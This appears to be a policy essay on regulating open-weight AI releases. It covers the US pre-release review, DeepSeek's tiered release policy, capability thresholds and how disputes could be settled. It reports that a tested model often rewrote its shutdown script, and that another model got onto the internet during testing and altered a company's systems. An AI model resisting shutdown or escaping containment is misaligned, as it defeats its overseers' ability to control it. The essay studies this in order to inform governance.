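The United States has set up a voluntary review of powerful models before release, but its treatment of open weights has been confused. An executive order of 2 June 2026 called for a framework that would let developers give the government early access to their models for cybersecurity testing. The White House met its 1 August deadline but would not disclose what the framework contained, who had seen it or when companies would start using it (Constantin, 2026, *The White House says its AI framework is done*).

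Details leaked within days. The review would cover only closed American models with state-of-the-art hacking abilities, according to Ramkumar (2026), in *White House AI Guidelines Exempt U.S. Open Models From Government Review*. *White House AI vetting plan to exempt lower-cost ‘open’ models* (Dahlkamp, Bordelon and Haslett, 2026) reports the same exemption, citing three people familiar with the policy. MacCarthy attributes the exemption partly to a campaign by the chipmaker Nvidia and the Little Tech Association, an industry group, to prevent restrictions on Chinese open-weight models. In MacCarthy's view, the exemption went further than they needed.

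*Trump’s AI exemption isn’t an oversight gap. It’s a national security masterstroke*, a Washington Examiner opinion piece, makes a serious argument for the exemption. It observes that a closed developer controls a particular model and its safeguards, so a review can examine a specific system. An open-weight model keeps changing after publication, which is a good reason to distrust a review that tests only the version with safeguards. It is also a reason for reviewers to remove the safeguards and test modifications before release, while they can still influence the decision.

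In a letter Microsoft (2026) published in August, industry supporters of open weights argued that openness lets a broad community find weaknesses and develop safeguards, though most of that work happens after the release decision.

MacCarthy's own example shows how odd the exemption's effects could be. During security testing, Meta's closed model Muse Spark 1.1 got onto the internet through a testing company's mistake and altered another company's systems. Meta planned to publish the weights of the next version, 1.2. The decision to publish would have exempted version 1.2 from the review, even though publishing the weights would have made any mistake permanent.

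The White House soon seemed to reconsider exempting open-weight models. On 13 August, PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026) cited a WIRED report that officials were preparing to include these models once they reached frontier-level capabilities. Two weeks later, *NSA wants access to ‘all’ AI models, top official says* (DiMolfetta, 2026) reported that a senior official of the National Security Agency (NSA), which has a key role in the testing, said the agency wanted access to "all" models but did not name the companies taking part. On 10 September, CBS News reported that the White House had still not published the framework. Without a public text, open-weight developers and foreign governments cannot tell whether the exemption still applies.

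If the White House does include open-weight models, which ones it covers will depend on what "frontier-level" means. If it means matching the best closed models, nearly all open-weight models would fall just short, however dangerous they had become, because they usually trail the best closed models by a few months. A fixed level of ability would avoid this problem. The order is also about cybersecurity, so a review under it might reveal little about biological risks.

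The review is voluntary, but industry executives told Ramkumar that skipping it would be risky, especially if safety concerns came up later. MacCarthy thinks the threat of export controls makes it voluntary in name only. That pressure works on American companies, but a Chinese developer seems to have less reason to give the NSA an unpublished model. A shared system would therefore probably need testers in several countries who accept one another's results.

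### What a test cannot bound

A test shows what the testers managed to get out of a model. Somebody with more time or a better idea may get more.

Repeated attempts alone can greatly increase a model's success rate. Wallace and colleagues estimated that gpt-oss would solve 75% of professional-level hacking puzzles if it had 367 attempts at each. They thought that many attempts might be practical for a well-funded group searching public code for flaws, but would probably deter someone trying to stay unnoticed on a live system.

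Testing cannot easily rule out such attackers. Suppose a model fails all 60 of its attempts to break into a test network. If the attempts are independent, the testers can be 95% confident that its success rate is below 5%. But the rate could still be 4%, and an attacker who made 100 attempts at that rate would have about a 98% chance of getting in at least once. To be 95% confident that an attacker making 100 attempts had less than a 5% chance of getting in, the testers would need to see nearly 6,000 failures in a row.

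That calculation also assumes that the attacker uses the same model and tools as the testers. Casper and colleagues note that research on tampering has concentrated on fine-tuning, but merging models, compressing them or removing parts of them can also weaken safety. In some cases, a little fine-tuning or more rounds of reasoning have raised a model's abilities well above those advertised.

The danger could also come from someone with good intentions. METR mentions a biology start-up that does major retraining for its own work and then publishes the improved weights. OpenAI's study did not cover this case, because it assumed an attacker with fewer resources.

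Repeated testing can partly compensate. Thinking Machines proposes widening access in stages, such as a monitored service followed by fine-tuning on the developer's servers, and moving to the next stage only when the evidence supports it. Casper and colleagues explain that hosted fine-tuning could be informative because a developer preparing for release would want to see realistic misuse. The developer would not normally restrict what people trained the model on, so malicious users would have little reason to disguise their data. This stage carries some risk, but the developer can still end it.

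Testers should also retest models after publication. They cannot recall the weights, but they can warn defenders and measure how much users have improved the models. That measurement could help set a safety margin, the gap an agreement requires between a model's assessed risk and the unacceptable level. For example, if users had raised the last few open-weight models' scores on a hacking test by up to 15 points in the year after release, a new model that scored 10 points below the unacceptable level would be too close to it to publish.

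The right margin would differ between fields. Extra training and a browser helped gpt-oss far more in biology than in hacking, though the difference may not be the same for current models. A wide margin would also prevent the release of some models that would have been safe. A margin based on past gains offers little protection against a new technique that adds much more than any earlier one, and testers might discover such a technique only after the weights were public.

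## Capability thresholds for withholding a model

A safety margin is only useful once the parties have agreed on the level of danger a model must stay below. An absolute threshold sets that level by what the model could help someone do, such as helping a novice make a known pathogen. A relative threshold sets it by how the model compares with others that people can already use. The choice matters a great deal for open weights, because every strong release changes the models that a relative threshold compares against. DeepSeek's policy of 3 December 2026 combines both kinds.

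### What each kind of threshold needs

Before testers can apply an absolute threshold, the parties have to describe the harm they want to prevent. "Dangerous in biology" is too vague to test. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework, its policy on severe risks, was more specific. A model was rated "High" in biology and chemistry if it could meaningfully help people with basic technical training to create known threats, compared with what they could do with the tools available in 2021. From that description, a tester can work out whom to recruit, what task to imitate and what to give the control group.

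Running an experiment to measure how much a model helps novices with a dangerous task is expensive. Suppose that 5% of novices can complete a harmless version of the task with ordinary resources, and 12% can with the model. Testers would need about 250 people in each group to have an 80% chance of detecting that difference at the usual level of statistical significance. Few developers are likely to wait for that, so they use substitutes such as question sets and simulated networks. Someone then has to judge what score corresponds to the danger described in the threshold, and honest experts can easily disagree.

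Parties can set a relative threshold without a theory of how a harm would come about. Testers run the same tests on the new model and a reference model and compare the results. The parties still have to agree on which models count as references, how large a difference matters, and the date of the comparison. For example, DeepSeek published V4 Pro in August 2026, and it could look safer when compared with the best models of November than with those available at its release.

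The same model could be released under a relative threshold, which compares it with other models, and withheld under an absolute one, which is based only on the harm it could do. If several public models could already help someone attack a power grid, a slightly weaker model could be released under a relative threshold even if it could help with such an attack too. A model far ahead of its rivals would be withheld under that threshold, even if it could not do serious harm.

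### DeepSeek's three tiers

DeepSeek offers its models through a hosted service and as downloadable weights. According to ChinaTechNews, each channel now needs its own approval, so a model that DeepSeek has cleared for hosting does not automatically qualify for publication. This makes it easier to withhold the weights, because the company can still sell access to the model.

DeepSeek's policy covers cyberattacks, chemical and biological risks, harmful manipulation, and loss of control. DeepSeek defines loss of control as a situation in which people can no longer reliably steer, modify or shut down a model, according to Zhao (2026) in the Beijing News. DeepSeek grades a model separately in each area and ignores its overall ranking. An overall ranking could hide exceptional hacking ability in a model that was mediocre at most other things.

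In each area, DeepSeek assesses what the model can do, whether it tends to do it, and whether the safeguards available in that channel would reduce the risk enough. It also compares the model with the strongest downloadable model and the leading closed models available through an API. This comparison determines the tier. Yicai Global's *China's DeepSeek Releases AI Risk Management Policy* (2026) summarises the conditions for each tier.

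| Tier | Position in a risk area | Conditions for publishing the weights |
|---|---|---|
| L1 | Below the strongest open-weight model | The standard safety assessment, including a test without external guardrails |
| L2 | Level with or above the strongest open-weight model, but below the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis, strict mitigations and approval by DeepSeek's ethics committee |
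| L3 | Level with or above the leading closed models | Also a red-line analysis that finds a safety margin, which DeepSeek must document internally |

A red line is a level of risk that DeepSeek considers unacceptable. The policy refers to red-line categories from a framework by Concordia AI and the Shanghai AI Laboratory. Concordia AI is the safety organisation that tested V4 Pro.

For an L2 model, DeepSeek must prioritize mitigations that still work after publication, according to Cheng (2026) in the Chinese technology outlet Zhidongxi. Filtering the training data would qualify, but a filter on DeepSeek's own servers would not. The company must also consider a staged release, but does not have to use one.

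The default for an L3 model is to withhold the weights unless the red-line analysis shows a safety margin. The Chinese news site ifeng reports that if DeepSeek judges the risk remaining after mitigation unacceptable, it can pause the release, replace the model with another version or remove the dangerous ability.

DeepSeek therefore uses the relative comparison to decide how closely to examine a model, and is supposed to use the red line to decide whether to publish it. This is a sensible way to save effort, but it leaves a gap because models at L1, the lowest level, do not need a red-line analysis. If the strongest open-weight model had already crossed a red line, a slightly weaker model might have crossed it too, and DeepSeek could publish that model after a standard assessment. DeepSeek does promise not to release any model whose remaining risk it finds unacceptable, but for an L1 model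 it would have to notice that risk without the analysis most likely to reveal it.

The strictest tier, L3, may also stay nearly empty. Open-weight models usually trail the best closed ones, so most of DeepSeek's strongest releases would probably fall into L2. Only L3 explicitly requires a documented margin. An agreement that borrowed these tiers should extend that requirement to L2, where it would cover many more models.

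### What outsiders cannot check

Once DeepSeek has published a model, anyone can compare it with the strongest open-weight model of the day. Outsiders can therefore challenge a claim that the model belonged in L1, but only after it is too late to stop the release. Other parts of the policy are harder to check.

It isn't entirely clear whether DeepSeek's tiers compare models by ability or by risk. Liu describes the tiers in terms of a model's abilities, but Cheng describes L1 in terms of its risk. Concordia AI found that V4 Pro's dangerous abilities were below those of the best open-weight models in every area, which would put it in L1 throughout if the tiers measure ability. But Concordia also found that V4 Pro was clearly more willing than the other models to attempt persuasion on harmful topics, and that it often rewrote its shutdown script. If the tiers measure risk, V4 Pro might belong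 in a higher one for manipulation or loss of control. Concordia warns that a model with weaker dangerous abilities isn't necessarily safer to deploy.

DeepSeek relies on expert judgement and sets no fixed numerical limits, so two panels of experts could follow the policy, look at the same scores, and still disagree about whether a model crosses a red line. DeepSeek has also not promised to publish its full margin analysis, so readers may learn that the company found a margin but not how large it was.

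Closed models are especially difficult to compare against because DeepSeek can reach them only through an API, where refusals and filters conceal some of what they can do. If DeepSeek counts a refusal as an inability, the closed models will look weaker than they are, and it may wrongly place its own model in L3. If it adjusts for refusals, the tier could depend on the size of the adjustment. Some of the strongest closed models are available only to selected users, so DeepSeek may be unable to test them.

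Insiders also make the final decision, through an ethics committee of at least seven members drawn from DeepSeek's management, security, legal, policy, model, product and operations teams. It may invite outside experts when it considers this necessary. Some of these teams presumably want their work published, and none of them is accountable to another party to an agreement.

An agreement could fix much of this without making the details public. Before each release, the developer would give the other parties' testing institutes its list of reference models, the scores, any allowance for refusals and the margin. The institutes could then repeat the comparison, and a separate procedure would settle disputes.

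### What other developers require

In 2025, Özcan and colleagues found no common standard for when a developer should publish weights. One company could judge a model too dangerous to release while another published a similar one with minimal evaluation. Companies still decide this very differently.

When Moonshot introduced Kimi K3.1 Pro in October 2026, it announced that it had reduced the model's ability to carry out cyberattacks, according to Reuters' *Moonshot Curbs Hacking Ability In New Kimi Model* (2026). It then published the weights on schedule. Other parties can't tell from this mitigation what level of ability would have made Moonshot withhold the model. Even after the reduction, Kimi matched a closed model from June in British government tests. Under DeepSeek's system, it would probably have been an L2 model for hacking, and its release would have needed a red-line analysis and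 a committee's approval.

Governments had a chance to examine Kimi K3, the previous version, before its weights were published. Moonshot launched it as a service on 16 July 2026 and planned to publish the weights by 27 July. British and American government testers jointly assessed its hacking abilities (UK AISI / CAISI, 2026). Moonshot then released the weights, and the model scored close to leading Western ones on popular benchmarks, according to The Decoder's *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3 open weights and infrastructure* (2026). Those benchmarks measure general ability, so they are weak evidence of which tier the model would have reached in any one risk area.

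Alibaba seems to have decided which Qwen weights to publish mainly for commercial reasons. From September 2025 it kept its most capable models behind a paid API and published smaller ones, the newsletter AI Central reported. In August 2026 it published the weights of a flagship model, Qwen3.8, under a custom licence that restricts competing businesses with more than $50 million in revenue, according to Forkast's *Open Weights, Closed Revenue Ceiling* (2026). The revenue limit protects Alibaba's sales but does not restrict dangerous uses.

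Thinking Machines Lab came closer to an absolute standard when it decided that matching existing open-weight models was not enough to justify releasing Inkling. Sixteen companies had already promised to set absolute limits when they signed the Frontier AI Safety Commitments at a summit in Seoul in May 2024. They agreed to define the level at which a severe risk would become intolerable, and not to develop or deploy a model if they could not keep its risk below that level. The signatories included Meta, Mistral, Amazon, OpenAI and the Chinese company Zhipu, now called Z.ai. DeepSeek, Moonshot and Alibaba did not sign.

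Each company could choose its own threshold, so the pledge was easy to sign but hard to enforce. Z.ai later published GLM-5.3, which has strong hacking abilities, and whether that broke the pledge depends on what Z.ai considered intolerable. Meta did write down its limits, in February 2025. It would not release a model that gave significant help towards a catastrophe, and it would stop developing one that would "uniquely enable" one. Özcan and colleagues pointed out that Meta published the Llama 4 weights soon afterwards without a public assessment against those limits. Meta's framework had not committed it to publishing one.

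The word "uniquely" also reintroduces a comparison with other models. A model can't uniquely enable something that a rival's model already makes possible, so Meta's strictest limit could become easier to stay within whenever a competitor released a dangerous model.

### How a relative threshold drifts

Suppose that an agreement lets developers publish any model that is no more than 5% more capable, on some dangerous task, than the best open-weight model already available. Each release then becomes the reference for the next. If every developer uses the full allowance, ability after ten releases is

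1.05¹⁰ ≈ 1.63

times the starting level, a rise of 63%. It doubles by the fifteenth release. Nobody has broken the rule, and nobody ever decided that a doubling was acceptable. Five developers that each published two flagship models a year would reach ten releases in twelve months.

A modest rise in a score can also mean a much larger rise in danger. If a cyberattack has 20 independent steps, all of which must succeed, a model that completes each step 80% of the time will complete the whole attack about 1% of the time. Four successive relative improvements of 5% raise the success rate to about 97% for each step and about 57% for the whole attack. The numbers are invented, and real attackers can retry failed steps, but the calculation shows why an allowance that looks cautious on a test of single steps may be far too generous.

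Forbidding any increase would not completely solve the problem, because tests are noisy. If they can't distinguish models that differ by less than 5%, a developer can honestly classify a slightly stronger model as equal to the reference. Over several releases, those undetected differences can add up in the same way.

DeepSeek's policy also drifts, because the boundary of L3 depends on the leading closed models and rises whenever a company launches a stronger one. DeepSeek could withhold a model in L3, wait until closed models had overtaken it, and then assess the same model as L2. This is partly reasonable, since defenders may have used the time to prepare. But the model would be as dangerous in an attacker's hands as before, and the delay alone would not prove that anyone had repaired anything.

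According to Cheng, the policy requires DeepSeek to record each risk's severity, likelihood and uncertainty, and the release's marginal and cumulative contributions to it. Recording the cumulative contribution is a useful remedy because it should reveal the slow build-up of risk that separate comparisons miss. The requirement would restrain DeepSeek more if the company also set a limit on accumulated risk.

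The simplest protection is a fixed reference point. The parties could choose a set of models on the day the agreement begins and allow a total increase of, say, 20% over them. Under the 5% rule, the fourth full step would exceed that limit. OpenAI's comparison with the tools of 2021 works similarly, because later releases don't change what people could do in 2021.

A fixed reference will eventually become outdated. As defenders repair software and improve their monitoring, an ability that was dangerous in 2026 may become fairly harmless. The parties should be able to change the reference, but only by deciding to and giving their reasons, so that one developer's release cannot change it automatically.

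### When a similar model is already public

Supporters of relative thresholds argue, with good reason, that withholding a model protects nobody if anyone can already download another that does the same dangerous thing equally well. It also deprives users of a product and gives business to a less careful competitor. An absolute threshold with no exceptions could require developers to withhold such a model for years.

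The argument is strongest when the existing model is equivalent for an attacker, meaning that it is open-weight, similarly cheap to run and at least as easy to modify. A closed model with the same abilities is a poor substitute because its developer can still intervene. An open-weight model that needs a rack of expensive servers is also a poor substitute for one that runs on a gaming computer, even if they score the same.

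The same reasoning applies to the benefits of release. If a new model adds almost no risk because people already have its equal, it probably adds little for honest users either. A developer may still have good reasons to publish it, such as a better licence, lower running costs or better performance in a particular language. But the developer can't easily claim that a model is too similar to its rivals to add danger and also that it is a major advance. Both claims can be true only if the improvement is in harmless abilities, which testers can check by grading each ability separately.

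A purely relative rule also lets the least cautious developer set the limit for everyone. One reckless release by a company outside the agreement would permit every party to publish an equally dangerous model. Each additional model might add only a little risk, but the parties would no longer have a reason to withhold such models.

An agreement could handle this with a narrow exception to an absolute threshold. A developer that wanted to publish a model above the threshold would have to show that an equivalent open-weight model was already widely used, and the other parties would have to accept the evidence before the release. In 2025, OpenAI reserved a similar option to relax its requirements if a rival released a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. It promised to announce any such change and to check that it would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm. OpenAI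 would have made that judgement itself, but an agreement should give the decision to somebody else.

### What withholding costs

Withholding a model means losing the benefits of open weights, which is the main reason an agreement shouldn't set its thresholds as low as possible. DeepSeek argues in its policy that open weights speed up research, encourage innovation, let outsiders inspect a model's behaviour, keep data under local control and make users less dependent on any single provider.

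Open weights benefit research. Universities including Stanford and Berkeley have built efficient models on top of Alibaba's Qwen, according to an enthusiastic account by the World Internet Conference (2025). Few academic groups could afford to train such a base model, and a hosted service would not let them alter it freely. But much of this work doesn't require the most dangerous model available. A threshold that affected only the few most capable models would leave researchers with many others, though it would hurt those who study the safety of the strongest systems.

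Open weights also support competition. In the Shanghai Municipal Government's *Alibaba Cloud ramps up efforts in open-source AI* (2025), Pan Helin, a member of an expert committee under China's industry ministry, argued that they let start-ups and small businesses build their own models cheaply. Dille (2026) reported in *Trade group urges lawmakers to preserve access to open-weight AI models* that the Business Software Alliance, an American trade group, made a similar case about lower costs in December 2026. These benefits are hard to quantify. Özcan and colleagues cite an estimate that open-source software will eventually contribute about 2.2% of national income, but they found few studies of open-weight AI.

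Publishing the weights can also relieve a shortage of computing power, because other companies can then host the model. Moonshot stopped accepting new subscriptions three days after it unveiled Kimi K3 because demand had exceeded its capacity, according to Scientific American's *China’s open AI strategy is changing the race*. If an agreement had required Moonshot to withhold the weights, many customers would have had to wait or go elsewhere, unless Moonshot had licensed the model to a few trusted hosts.

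Local control is the hardest benefit of open weights to replace. If DeepSeek offered its strongest model only through its own service, a European hospital would have to send patient data to an outside provider to use it. Many hospitals could not do that, so they would use an older open-weight model or none. A licensed host in the hospital's country could solve the privacy problem, but the hospital would still depend on an outside company.

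Supporters of open release also argue that withholding hurts defenders. A security team with the weights can search its own code for flaws without showing it to anyone, and can adapt the model to its own systems. The argument is serious in cybersecurity, where attackers and defenders use similar skills. It is less convincing in biology, where a model can explain in minutes how to make a pathogen more dangerous, but a vaccine may take months to develop and distribute. An agreement could therefore reasonably set a stricter threshold for biology than for hacking. It could also let approved security teams run a withheld model on their own machines, although each additional copy would give thieves another target.

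## Settling disputes over whether a threshold has been crossed

Suppose a developer's tests put a new model below an agreed threshold and a government institute's tests put it above. The parties then need a formal ruling on whether the model has crossed the threshold. If the agreement provides no way to get one, the developer's view will prevail, because the developer holds the weights and can publish them.

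### Why the parties will disagree

Two careful teams can reach different results by chance alone. If a model succeeds at 60% of hacking tasks of a certain kind, and two teams each test it on 50 of them chosen at random, their scores will differ by ten percentage points or more over a third of the time. If the threshold is anywhere near 60%, one team may well report that the model has crossed it and the other that it has not. With 1,000 tasks each, a ten-point gap would almost never happen, but few testers can afford to build 1,000 realistic attacks.

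Teams also differ in how hard they work to draw out a model's abilities. A sample safety policy from METR has developers try several agent scaffolds (software that lets a model use tools and work through many steps), train the model to use tools, and read its transcripts for simple failures. A developer that skips this work can honestly report a lower score than an institute that does it. Disagreements about measurement can last for years, as the American argument over the size of Soviet nuclear tests did.

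Some of the evidence will be secret. An intelligence agency may know that a hostile group is waiting for a particular model and refuse to say how it knows. A developer may refuse to show its best training methods to an institute whose staff could later work for a rival.

Nearly everyone qualified to judge whether a threshold has been crossed also has something to gain from the decision. Companies that sell access to closed models lose customers to free ones, so they benefit from any ruling that keeps a strong open-weight model off the market. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, called for slower AI development in September 2026. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) pointed out that Anthropic was then ahead of its competitors and preparing to sell shares to the public. Amodei may still be right, but Anthropic's position explains why rivals would want to check its evidence for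 themselves.

The parties may not agree on what counts as a catastrophe. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as thousands of people dead or gravely injured, or hundreds of billions of dollars in damage. A draft bill that Anthropic has circulated in Congress sets the threshold at more than 50 people killed or injured, or more than $1 billion in damage, according to Bloomberg's *Anthropic Pitches AI Safety Bill to Lawmakers* (2026). A cyberattack that did $20 billion of damage and hurt nobody would cross the bill's threshold but not OpenAI's.

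### Undefined terms in current proposals

The White House's voluntary review reportedly applies to closed models with "state-of-the-art" hacking abilities, but outsiders cannot tell whether the framework defines that term because it is unpublished. *A secret AI review framework is an incumbent advantage* (Stan, 2026) reported that the White House had shown the framework only to selected companies when more than 25 organisations asked it to publish the document in September.

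The definition of a term such as "frontier-level" could decide whether a model needs a review at all. At hacking, for example, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro would probably fall short of the best models of the day but match those of six months earlier. Somebody would also have to decide whether to count models that companies have built but not released. METR's sample policy avoids most of these questions by listing benchmark scores, set somewhat below the best results as of a stated date.

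Two proposals of 30 November 2026 have similar gaps. In OpenAI's *People must remain in control of the future*, chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman argue for limits on how capable AI becomes relative to people. Developers would raise the limits as safety methods improved. OpenAI favours measuring progress by perplexity, a score of how well a model predicts text, where lower scores are better. A model that always gave the actual next word a probability of one in four would score 4.

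Perplexity would prevent some arguments because anyone with the weights can calculate it on a fixed text and get almost exactly the same number each time. The parties would still have to agree on the text, keep it out of the training data, and allow for differences in how models divide text into units. But perplexity is a poor guide to any one danger, because fine-tuning can make a model much better at hacking without making it better at predicting ordinary text. Constantin (2026) noted in *OpenAI wants limits on how much smarter than people AI can get* that Altman and Brockman also left out where the first limit should be, who would check compliance, and what would happen to a company that broke the rules.

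Alongside its proposal, Anthropic committed to wait 14 days after training any model that "advances the frontier" before using it for research on improving later models, according to Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO delays model training, urges AI guardrails*. Anthropic can easily apply that phrase to itself. But in an agreement, a company that wanted to avoid the wait could claim that its model only equalled a rival's, and this might be hard to check because the rival's best model could be secret.

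### The parts of a procedure

An agreement must first specify who may object to a planned release. If only governments may, a developer's own government can protect it by staying silent, and other governments may hesitate for diplomatic reasons. If anyone may, the panel will spend its time on unfounded complaints. One compromise would let the parties' testing institutes and member developers object directly, within perhaps ten days of receiving the test report. University researchers and security companies could send evidence to an institute, which would have to reply.

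Whoever decides the dispute needs access to the weights. The most useful evidence is usually a new test with the safeguards off, run by people who work for neither side, on files whose hash matches the version the developer plans to publish. Both sides could suggest methods and check the results. If some evidence must stay secret, panel members with security clearance could read it, but the developer should get at least a summary and a chance to respond.

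The panel settling a dispute should answer a narrow question, such as whether the model can break into a certain kind of network within an agreed budget. If it has to decide whether a model is "too dangerous to release", it must weigh jobs, research, national pride and many other concerns that the parties already weighed when they chose the threshold.

The voting rule can decide whether a model is released. On a panel of nine, any three members can allow the release if seven votes are needed to find the threshold crossed, and any three can block it if seven votes are needed to clear the model. A simple majority treats both sides alike, but one member could reverse a 5–4 result by changing their mind.

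The two sides need different rights of appeal because publication is irreversible. An objector that loses must appeal before the developer publishes, while a developer that loses can appeal months later and still publish if it wins. The agreement could give objectors a few days to appeal, on grounds such as a serious mistake in the testing, and let developers appeal whenever they have new evidence.

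### Holding the weights while a ruling is pending

A ruling comes too late if the developer publishes the weights while the panel is still testing. An interim hold prevents this by requiring the developer to keep the weights private until the panel rules.

The case for a hold follows from the earlier argument for waiting, with the same costs of 1 for waiting and 200 for a dangerous release. If the chance of danger is *p* and the hold settles the question, it prevents an expected loss of 200*p*, so it pays whenever

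200*p* > 1, or *p* > 0.5%.

An objector can therefore justify a hold without showing that a model is probably dangerous. A credible test result that leaves a 2% chance of danger would be enough, because the hold would prevent an expected loss of 4 while causing a loss of 1.

The result depends on the hold being short and informative. If the panel's tests would detect only a quarter of dangerous models, the hold is worthwhile only if the chance that the model is dangerous is above 2%. If each fortnight of delay counts as a loss of 1 and the hold lasts 20 weeks, the total loss is 10, and even with a conclusive test the hold is worthwhile only if that chance is above 5%.

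Developers sometimes restrain themselves while they investigate whether a model has crossed a threshold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* describes preliminary evidence that the company's forthcoming Astra model might have reached "Critical", the top level for hacking in its safety policy. OpenAI temporarily slowed its work to strengthen its safeguards. It acted on a possibility, as a developer should under an interim hold, but it was free to decide when to speed up again.

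A hold costs the developer less if it covers only the weights, because the developer can still sell access to the model, as Moonshot did with Kimi before publishing its weights.

### How rivals could abuse holds

Rivals would have good reason to object to a strong model whether or not they thought it dangerous. By Raschka's measure, Kimi was 64 days behind the best closed models when its weights came out. A 30-day hold would have made that 94 days, and some customers might have signed contracts with a competitor in the meantime. Four rivals objecting one after another could delay a release by four months.

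Too many weak objections would also make holds do more harm than good. If only one objection in 400 concerned a dangerous model, the average hold would prevent an expected loss of 0.5 but cause a loss of 1. The parties would then be better off without holds, unless they could screen out most of the weak objections.

To screen objections, the panel could require a test result or other specific evidence from the objector, which one or two panel members would review within three days. The panel should hear all objections to a model together and allow a second hold only for evidence that nobody could reasonably have found in time for the first.

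Objectors could also pay a deposit, which they should lose only if the panel finds the objection baseless. If they lost it whenever an objection failed, a small research group with worrying evidence would stay silent, while a trillion-dollar company would consider the deposit a small price for delaying a competitor. For large companies, a limit of perhaps two unsuccessful objections a year might work better than a deposit.

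American federal courts use short holds with similar protections. In an emergency, a judge can issue a temporary restraining order before hearing the other side. The order normally expires after 14 days, and the judge can extend it only once unless the other side agrees. Applicants other than the federal government usually have to provide security to compensate the other side if the order turns out to be a mistake.

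Automatic expiry of a hold protects developers from a panel that never decides, but it also gives them a reason to stall. A developer that took three weeks to hand over working weights could use up most of a 30-day hold. The countdown should therefore start when the testers have what they need, and pause if the developer withdraws access.

The agreement must also specify what happens if the deadline passes without a ruling. Letting the developer publish at that point effectively puts the burden of proof on its opponents, while continuing the hold puts it on the developer. A reasonable rule would end the hold after 30 days unless a majority of the panel found specific evidence of danger and explained what another 30 days of testing would settle.

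### How much proof, and from whom

Anthropic's draft bill, which Politico published on 16 October 2026, puts nearly all the burden on the government. The Commerce Department could block a model only by persuading a federal judge that it posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of a catastrophe above the level set in the bill, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026). The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack, or the model evading its developer's control. Independent evaluators who found such a risk would have to report it to the department within 72 hours of finishing their assessment.

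Under the bill described by Hashim (2026) in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, the judge would decide every question "without deference" to the department or the evaluators. The judge would also have to consider how an order would harm the developer, its users and the public. Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode objected that the bill did not require the judge to consider the harm of releasing the model.

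The word "imminent" is a problem for open weights. A skilled group might need six months to create a serious biological threat using a published model, and investigators might know of no group that was planning to try. A judge could reasonably conclude that no attack was imminent and let the developer publish. If a group began work the next year, no court could take the weights back. The judge should instead ask whether the developer is about to make a serious risk permanent, even if an attack is not expected soon.

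Anthropic had reason to want a judge involved. Over the summer, export controls had forced it to shut down two of its most advanced models, after what Politico called "a whirlwind series of phone calls" between officials and company executives. A court would at least have heard both sides and given reasons. Anthony Cimino, Anthropic's head of federal affairs, has also said that the draft leaves out some provisions the company wants. Mowshowitz (2026), in *Anthropic Does Not Understand Why Its Draft Bill Was Unacceptable and Troubling*, replied that offering such a weak template was a bad sign.

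Anthropic asked for a slightly lower bar in California. In a 15 October letter to the governor, it proposed that the state's attorney general could ask a court to pause a model that posed a near-term risk of catastrophic harm, according to Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky*. The court could stop the model's release, its use inside the company, or further work on it. OpenAI's recommendations to the governor did not support such orders. The letter is hard to reconcile with the federal draft, which Hashim says was written to stop state courts from suspending models on these grounds. Cimino has said Anthropic will revise the draft's wording on state law.

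Buytaert, the Drupal founder, wants a high bar for a different reason. He favours open weights and fears that strict rules would protect the largest companies from competition. In *Responsibility follows control*, he argues that a government should block a release only with clear evidence that the release would make mass-casualty or comparable harm much easier, and that blocking it would meaningfully reduce the danger. In July 2026 he had seen no public evidence that any open-weight model met the first condition, though he expected that one eventually would.

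Altman and Brockman would require the developer to show that its safeguards were sufficient before it passed each threshold. This approach has merit because a developer knows its own model best. But nobody can prove that a published model will never help anyone do serious harm, so a strict panel could use such a rule to block nearly every release.

These positions are easier to reconcile if the standard of proof rises with the length of the restriction. In the earlier example, a safe release had a benefit of 10 and a dangerous one had a harm of 200. With those numbers, withholding a model permanently is worthwhile when the chance of danger exceeds about 4.8%. That is nearly ten times the chance that justifies a short hold, but much lower than Buytaert's standard would require.

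Buytaert could fairly reply that nobody can estimate such small probabilities, and that officials with the power to block a model over a 5% risk could block almost any model they disliked. This is a strong argument against asking a panel to guess the probability of a catastrophe. It is weaker if the panel only has to decide whether the model has a particular ability, because the parties have already agreed which abilities are too dangerous to publish. They can also build caution into the safety margin. The panel could then withhold a model if the evidence showed that it was more likely than not inside the margin, a standard courts routinely use.

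### Who should decide

The developer's own committee can decide fastest and knows the most. DeepSeek relies on one drawn from its management and staff. Such a committee could reasonably make the first decision, but it should not make the final one in a dispute with outsiders. Even some developers seem to accept this. *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight* (Stanton, 2026) reports that Amodei warned in late November that big technology companies should not be trusted to regulate themselves.

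A government institute has no product to sell and may have access to secret intelligence, but its independence depends on the government. The American testing centre, now called the Center for Advancing Innovation and Standards for Super Intelligence, belongs to the Commerce Department. In October 2026, Reuters relayed a report that three of the centre's senior officials would move to the White House and answer to two officials there (*US AI testing agency officials to move to White House*, 2026). In November, two former officials told the Associated Press that the White House had asked the centre's staff to report to it informally (ABC News, *Staff at the US center for AI safety are reporting*, 2026).

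Critics worry that the White House could alter or mute the centre's findings to please the industry. Others think being closer to the president could bring the centre more attention and money. It needs both, since its $10 million annual budget is about an eighth of its British counterpart's. It has lost two directors since April and stopped publishing its reports on AI systems. There is no public evidence that the White House has changed a finding. Even so, a Chinese developer would have little reason to accept a ruling from officials who answer to the American president, and American companies would feel the same about a Chinese institute.

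Courts are better protected from political pressure, and they can impose serious penalties on companies that ignore their orders. But judges rarely know how to assess a fine-tuning experiment, so they depend on expert witnesses. Cases can also take months, and an American judge has far more power over Amazon than over DeepSeek. Courts are therefore most useful for enforcing a ruling against a company in their own country and for checking that the panel followed its rules.

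A standing panel of experts from several countries is probably the best choice for the main decision. Its members could serve fixed terms that no single government could cut short, and declare any financial interest in a developer. The parties could bar members from ruling on models from their own country, though a panel with few Chinese or American members might then lack the people who know the models best. The panel would also need a permanent staff and secure computers, because it could not assemble them during a 30-day hold.

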